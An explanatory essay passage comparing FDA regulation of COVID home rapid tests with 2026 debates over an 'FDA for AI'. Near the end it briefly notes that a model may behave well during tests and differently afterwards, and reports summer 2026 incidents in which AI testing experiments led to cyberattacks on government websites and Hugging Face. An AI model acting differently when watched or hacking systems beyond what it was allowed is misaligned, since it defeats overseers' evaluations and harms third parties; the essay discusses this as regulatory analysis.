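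*Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Young, 2021) reports similar rates of symptomatic infection under both policies. The trial was designed to rule out an increase in transmission of 50% or more, and it did. That margin is generous, and only 162 of the schools took an active part. Still, the trial is randomized evidence that a negative rapid test was good enough to let an exposed teenager into a classroom.

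The trial didn't measure how many infections rapid tests prevent compared with doing nothing, because the alternative was quarantine, and schools in both groups were already testing pupils routinely. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a 2025 review, found a second randomized trial that reached the same conclusion about daily testing of contacts. The reviewers rated their certainty as moderate, partly because one modeling study had concluded that such policies could not contain outbreaks.

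### The American program

The program closest to Mina's idea was "Say Yes! COVID Test", which the NIH and the CDC ran in 2021. They gave away more than three million home tests in six communities between April and October, according to *Use of a Digital Assistant to Report COVID-19 Rapid Antigen Self-test Results*. *Exploring barriers and facilitators of implementing an at-home SARS-CoV-2 antigen self-testing intervention* reports that the program distributed 38,933 kits of 25 tests each in Hamilton County, Tennessee.

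The organizers planned to look for an effect in hospital admissions, reported cases and the amount of virus in sewage. But *At-home testing to mitigate community transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, the study's protocol, describes a non-randomized comparison, and vaccination was changing infection rates everywhere at the time, so a modest benefit would have been very hard to see. The program showed that health departments can hand out a lot of tests, but it is weak evidence on whether doing so reduces transmission.

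Handing out tests also doesn't ensure that people use them. *Developing a peer-led intervention to promote COVID-19 testing in low-income housing settings* cites a survey of about 359,000 adults between August 2021 and March 2022, in which only 5.9% of white respondents and 2.8% of Black respondents had used a home test in the previous 30 days. The survey was not a random sample, and tests were scarce for part of that time, but these rates were far below what weekly testing by everyone would require. *Community-driven secondary distribution of COVID-19 rapid antigen home tests*, a 2026 case study, describes a Chicago church network that passed on 8,386 tests through friends and relatives. Recipients were willing to test again, but the organizers learned the results of only 602 tests.

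None of these studies randomly assigned communities to receive home tests or not, so the claim that mass home testing would have stopped the epidemic still depends on models.

### How accurate the strips were

As both sides expected, rapid tests were better at detecting the virus in samples that contained more of it. *An optimized stepwise algorithm combining rapid antigen and RT-qPCR* (Halfon, Penaranda and colleagues, 2021) evaluated Abbott's Panbio strip in Marseille on 100 PCR-positive and 100 PCR-negative samples. The strip detected 72% of the positives. It detected 96% of those with more than about a million viral copies per milliliter, the level at which Larremore and colleagues considered people infectious, and 44% of the rest.

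Results for people without symptoms look worse, but they need careful interpretation. *Performance of SARS-CoV-2 antigen testing in symptomatic and asymptomatic adults* reports 88% sensitivity in people with symptoms and 33% in people without. The 33% is based on about six infected people, of whom the test missed four. Two of those four fell ill within five days, so they were evidently at the start of an infection rather than at its harmless end.

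The obvious remedy was to test again, and a large American study measured how well that works. *Design and implementation of a digital site-less clinical study* describes how 7,361 people without symptoms enrolled online between October 2021 and February 2022 and took an antigen test and a molecular test every 48 hours for 15 days. Of these, 154 had no symptoms and tested negative at the start, then became infected. *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection* (Soni, Herbert and Lin, 2023) reported that two home tests 48 hours apart detected 93% of infections in people with symptoms. In people without symptoms, two tests detected 63% and three detected 79%.

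These figures bear on whether repetition helps or the same people test negative every time. If misses were pure chance, a test that finds 63% of infections in two attempts would find about 77% in three. The observed 79% is very close, so there is no sign here of a large group whom the strips always miss. (The margins of error are wide enough to hide a small one.)

In August 2022 the FDA began advising people who tested negative to test again after 48 hours, and a third time if they had no symptoms. This was sensible, and roughly what Mina had been asking for two years earlier. It didn't completely vindicate him, though, because three tests at that interval take four days. Someone who is infectious for five days and tests positive only on the third test has already been able to infect others for most of that time.

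The FDA could also get these data without holding tests back. It generally authorized a test on the condition that its maker study repeat testing in people without symptoms after it was on sale.

### Recalls and false reassurance

Two failures seem to support the agency's caution. The first, Ellume's recall over false positives, is a reason to keep checking products after they go on sale. Ellume's test had passed the review that critics thought too strict. The fault arose in manufacturing and affected particular lots, so a clinical trial of earlier units could not have revealed it.

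The second concerns Innova, which made the test Liverpool used. In June 2021 the FDA told Americans to throw the test away or send it back. Innova had distributed it in the United States without authorization, and the FDA said the clinical data in its application appeared identical to data from other manufacturers. Britain's regulator reviewed its own evidence and allowed the country to keep using the test. Zhang and colleagues describe it as accurate enough for community screening, though it missed a small number of people with high viral loads. A regulator should object to copied data, but this test was useful despite the problems with Innova's application.

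The FDA's deeper worry was that people who tested negative would become careless. Skittrall (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 screening*, modeled this risk. In the model, daily testing with perfect cooperation prevented 70% of transmission, while weekly testing in a central laboratory, with realistic delays and dropouts, prevented 7%. If the weekly program also led everybody with minor symptoms to stop isolating, transmission was about 14% higher than with no program. Replacing the laboratory tests with daily rapid tests that people took themselves raised the reduction to 25%, so it would take more carelessness for the program to do net harm.

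Skittrall assumed the change in behavior and did not measure it. The field studies give some indirect evidence, because any infections that false reassurance caused are already in their results. Daily testing in English schools did not noticeably increase infections, and hospital admissions in Liverpool fell. But staff supervised the swabbing in both places, and the pupils still had to isolate outside school. Neither study examined people testing alone at home, who were the FDA's main concern.

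## Does the lesson carry over to AI?

Critics of the FDA concluded from the COVID tests that holding back an imperfect product can do more harm than selling it. In 2026, when the US government considered approving AI models before their release, opponents cited the delays in authorizing the tests as a warning.

### What Tabarrok and Cowen argued

Tabarrok began writing about the strips in July 2020 on Marginal Revolution, his blog with Cowen. In *Frequent, Fast, and Cheap is Better than Sensitive* (2020), he compared one $35 PCR test with seven $5 strips and called the FDA's demand for PCR-like accuracy "another deadly FDA mistake". A month later, in *Infected versus Infectious* (2020), he added that the two kinds of test have different advantages and are especially useful together. By 2021 he was arguing on the blog that a test good enough for Germans was good enough for Americans.

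Tabarrok wrote in *Testing Freedom* that the FDA has a vital role in making sure that a test measures what its maker says it does. He objected to the agency withholding accurate results because of what people might do with them. In 1972 a federal judge had ruled that a home pregnancy test was no more than "a test for news", and Tabarrok concluded that the First Amendment protects test results as speech. He made the same case to lawyers in "Freedom of the Test", which The Volokh Conspiracy excerpts in its *Journal of Free Speech Law* post. This argument applies to the FDA's fear of false reassurance, but less well to the 90% threshold, which was an accuracy check, though against a poor benchmark.

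In *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), a Niskanen Center interview, Tabarrok attributed the FDA's caution to officials being more likely to be blamed for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one. People can see who was hurt by a bad drug and which agency approved it, but those who die because of a delay never learn that a product could have saved them. He calls these unseen deaths an "invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore delay too much, even if she is honest and competent.

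Cowen was harsher. In October 2021 he asked on Marginal Revolution whether public health agencies wanted to maximize "their own status and control" or the expected value of outcomes for citizens, meaning the average of all possible outcomes weighted by their probability. He was writing about vaccine boosters, but the complaint fits his and Tabarrok's view of the tests.

Some evidence suggests that faster approval saves lives overall. Reason's *The COVID Reckoning Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026) cites University of Chicago economists who studied the FDA's faster drug approvals in the early 1990s. They estimated that earlier access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000. According to Tabarrok, a law under which drug companies pay for additional reviewers sped up approvals. If that explains most of the gain, the gain came mainly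 from hiring staff rather than from accepting weaker evidence.

Fear of blame can't be the whole explanation, however. German officials would also have been blamed for bad tests, yet they authorized far more tests than the FDA did. The FDA also moved quickly on COVID vaccines, for which Tabarrok gives it credit. He described a long-standing hostility within the agency to people testing themselves, which would explain why it was slower with test strips than with vaccines. The victims of delay are also sometimes visible. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments.

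### The 2026 dispute over an "FDA for AI"

The idea of regulating AI like drugs is older than this dispute. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an agency like the FDA to weigh the risks and benefits of large AI deployments. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky argued for such an agency from the history of the FDA, beginning with the sellers of snake oil. In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) replied that politicians understood the technology no better than its developers did, and that the biggest companies would shape the rules.

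In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article in the newsletter Out of Control, responded to Hassett with a list of the FDA's delays. The agency did not approve the beta blocker propranolol until 1968, three years after Europe, and took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure. The article also mentions COVID testing and the invisible graveyard. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) made a similar argument, citing delayed medicines.

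The comparison between COVID tests and AI models comes from people other than Tabarrok and Cowen, who were making different points about AI that autumn. Tabarrok (2026), in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety*, warned that AI increases the risk of pandemics because it can tutor people through laboratory work, and he called for better public defenses. Cowen favored light regulation for now because he expected later rules to become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026).

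On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before releasing them. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, stressed that sharing was voluntary. In July the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). Others doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) imagines a country without an FDA whose government offers drug companies a "voluntary" safety review, and a company that treats the review as optional. The Cato Institute (2026) feared that officials would use an FDA for AI to punish companies they disliked.

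By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Makers of home COVID tests were in a similar position until the FDA published its template in July 2020. After that, companies could at least read the 90% threshold, and critics could dispute it.

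The same month, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called for companies to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Hinton said that getting a drug past the FDA costs about a billion dollars and that AI should face requirements at least as demanding, according to a Chinese report (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

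### Which standard, for which use?

*Out of Control* discusses COVID testing in one sentence and doesn't compare test strips with AI models in any detail. Any part of the comparison below without a cited source is original analysis.

The critics' best argument was that the FDA judged the strips by the wrong standard. A better standard was available in principle, because everyone knew what the strips were for.

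The same general-purpose AI model may draft letters, write software and advise on medication. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group that favors stronger regulation, notes in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that makers of these systems seldom make specific claims that a regulator could test. If the FDA's mistake was to apply one standard to two uses of a test, applying one standard to every use of an AI model would be a bigger mistake. That is a reason not to demand high reliability for every use, and equally a reason not to assume that a model good enough for drafting letters is good enough for advising on medication.

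The two disputes are also about different properties. Nobody thought a rapid test was dangerous in itself, and the argument was about how well it worked. Hassett and Hinton want proof that an AI model is safe. In the Niskanen Center interview, Tabarrok agreed that the FDA should judge drugs only on safety and leave their effectiveness to doctors. So even the reform he favors for drugs would keep a safety check like the one Hassett proposed for AI.

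### How bad can the errors get?

When a rapid test missed an infection, the person usually behaved much as she would have without a test, although false reassurance could make things worse. A false positive kept someone at home for a few days. Another test could correct either mistake within days, but it could not undo any infections that had happened in the meantime.

Some AI errors are equally limited. But a model that can break into computers or help design a pathogen can also cause harm that would not otherwise have happened, and nobody knows how much. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA's drug regulation, and Ezell consider this uncertainty one of the two greatest obstacles to regulating AI like drugs (*An FDA for AI*, 2024). Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage, and they can estimate its probability from large trials. With the most advanced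 AI models, regulators can't yet list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probabilities. A model may also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

Carpenter and Ezell rightly add that imagining a terrible outcome doesn't justify the strictest possible rule. But under Cowen's own standard, expected value, a regulator must count a small chance of a very large harm. Doing so could change the answer for the most capable AI models, though it hardly did for COVID strips.

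A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas Ellume had to ask customers to find and discard their recalled tests. But if a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, people can keep copies and nobody can recall them. Release rules should therefore be stricter for published weights than for models that their developers can still withdraw.

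### Errors that every copy shares

Mina's plan relied on test strips missing infections independently, so that a second strip could catch what the first missed. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they share the same flaws. Running the model again may correct a chance error, but it won't reliably correct something the model has learned wrongly.

Suppose 10,000 doctors each treat one patient who should not get a certain drug, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of prescribing it anyway. About 100 patients will be harmed. Now suppose all the doctors rely on one model, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it recommend the drug every time. The expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are. A regulator might reasonably worry more about the second case.

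One advantage of shared flaws is that reviewers can learn about every copy by testing one. If reviewers find the flaw before release, they prevent all 10,000 errors, and if users find it afterwards, one correction fixes every copy. Paper strips vary more, as Ellume's faulty lots showed. Pre-release testing is therefore more worthwhile for AI than for strips, at least for flaws that testers know how to look for. This holds only while the copies stay identical. Carpenter and Ezell point out that other companies may retrain a model or build it into new software, which can change its risks and make the original evidence a poor guide.

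### Who is harmed, and who benefits?

A wrong COVID result could harm people who had never taken the test, but testing also protected them by keeping infectious people away. The people AI puts at risk don't always benefit from it. The AI Now Institute notes that employers, police forces and banks often use AI on people who have less power than they do and who may not know it is being used. An applicant whom a bank's model wrongly rejects gains little from the bank's savings. Tabarrok's argument that people have a right to know about their own bodies doesn't apply to these uses, because the person who chooses the product isn't the one who bears the risk.

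Benefits are also harder to measure for AI. The "invisible graveyard" argument requires an estimate of how many people the delayed product would have saved. Researchers could model this for the strips, although the usual figure of 117,000 deaths assumes a huge national program. For AI in general, Out of Control lists faster diagnoses, drug discovery and better cybersecurity, but doesn't estimate how much a delay would reduce these benefits. The AI Now Institute argues that clear evidence of AI's benefits is lacking and that regulators should examine benefits alongside risks. Out of Control agrees that a safety review should count the benefits it delays.

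The length of the delay matters a great deal. Out of Control contrasts AI models, which often last only 10 to 15 months, with drugs that take 10 to 15 years, but the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, so it includes research as well as regulation. A 30-day review would take up roughly 7% to 10% of a model's life. People could also use the previous model in the meantime, while Americans who wanted a home COVID test in the summer of 2020 had nothing. But a model that took a year to review would be nearly obsolete by the time it was approved.

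### What drug-style regulation could still offer

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. This works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product and its maker, see whether the tests took place, and stop unapproved sales. They doubt that AI meets these conditions yet. A developer could train a model without telling anyone, or move to a country with weaker rules. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that data centers might be able to detect it, but cheaper methods could bring in many smaller developers.

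Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. A regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so the power to refuse approval makes companies do more testing. Companies that hope to get future products approved also have a reason to behave well. The FDA gained this power over drugs gradually. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies have had to prove effectiveness only since 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with reporting requirements and learn which tests are informative. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harm might come before the regulators have learned enough.

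The AI Now Institute puts more weight on the information the FDA obtains. Drug companies must submit large amounts of internal data, some of which the FDA makes public. The agency also does its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the companies' conclusions, and keeps a database of harmful side effects. Companies cooperate because they can't sell their drugs otherwise, whereas big technology firms can treat fines as a cost of doing business.

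The COVID tests partly support this. The FDA's conditions of authorization produced useful data on repeat testing, but the agency had also refused to consider results broken down by viral load. A regulator that controls the market can demand evidence, but the public benefits only if it demands the right evidence.

If a product is released first and studied later, the studies may not get done. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. A regulator who accepts less evidence at the start needs a way to make companies provide the rest, such as a permission that expires unless they submit the data.

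### A hypothetical acne prescriber

Regulators can approve an AI system for a narrow use and loosen supervision in stages. Suppose a state let an AI system write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

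Such a scheme would do well on most of the points above. The system would have one use, so a regulator could judge it for that use. The treatments would be mild, the patient who took the risk would also get the benefit, and the state could stop the scheme. A bad rule for choosing treatments would still affect every similar patient, but physicians would see the early cases.

These numbers would be too small to rule out rare problems. If physicians found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. That may be low enough for acne cream, but the state would need a longer period of full review before it let an AI system prescribe a drug that can kill.

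### Break-ins during testing

The hacking incidents of summer 2026 were very different from this. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe badly designed experiments by AI companies that led to cyberattacks on government websites in Australia and the United States and on firms such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of experiments going wrong. In their view, the companies' procedures for developing and testing models were too weak to prevent foreseeable harm.

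The victims were third parties who couldn't limit the damage in advance, as a state could with a short list of acne creams. The COVID dispute has no counterpart to this, because a test strip in a developer's laboratory can't infect anybody.

Approval before release would have come too late in these incidents because, as MacCarthy and Beier point out, the models were not yet available to the public. They want policymakers to oversee how companies conduct AI research and testing. Carpenter and Ezell raised the same problem two years earlier, asking whether developers should need permission for some pre-release activities, such as large training runs.

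Pre-release approval could even add to this risk. A regulator who wanted proof that a model can't hack would have to ask companies for more hacking tests, each of which could go wrong in the same way. An approval rule would need to set standards for containing the model during testing as well as for the test results.
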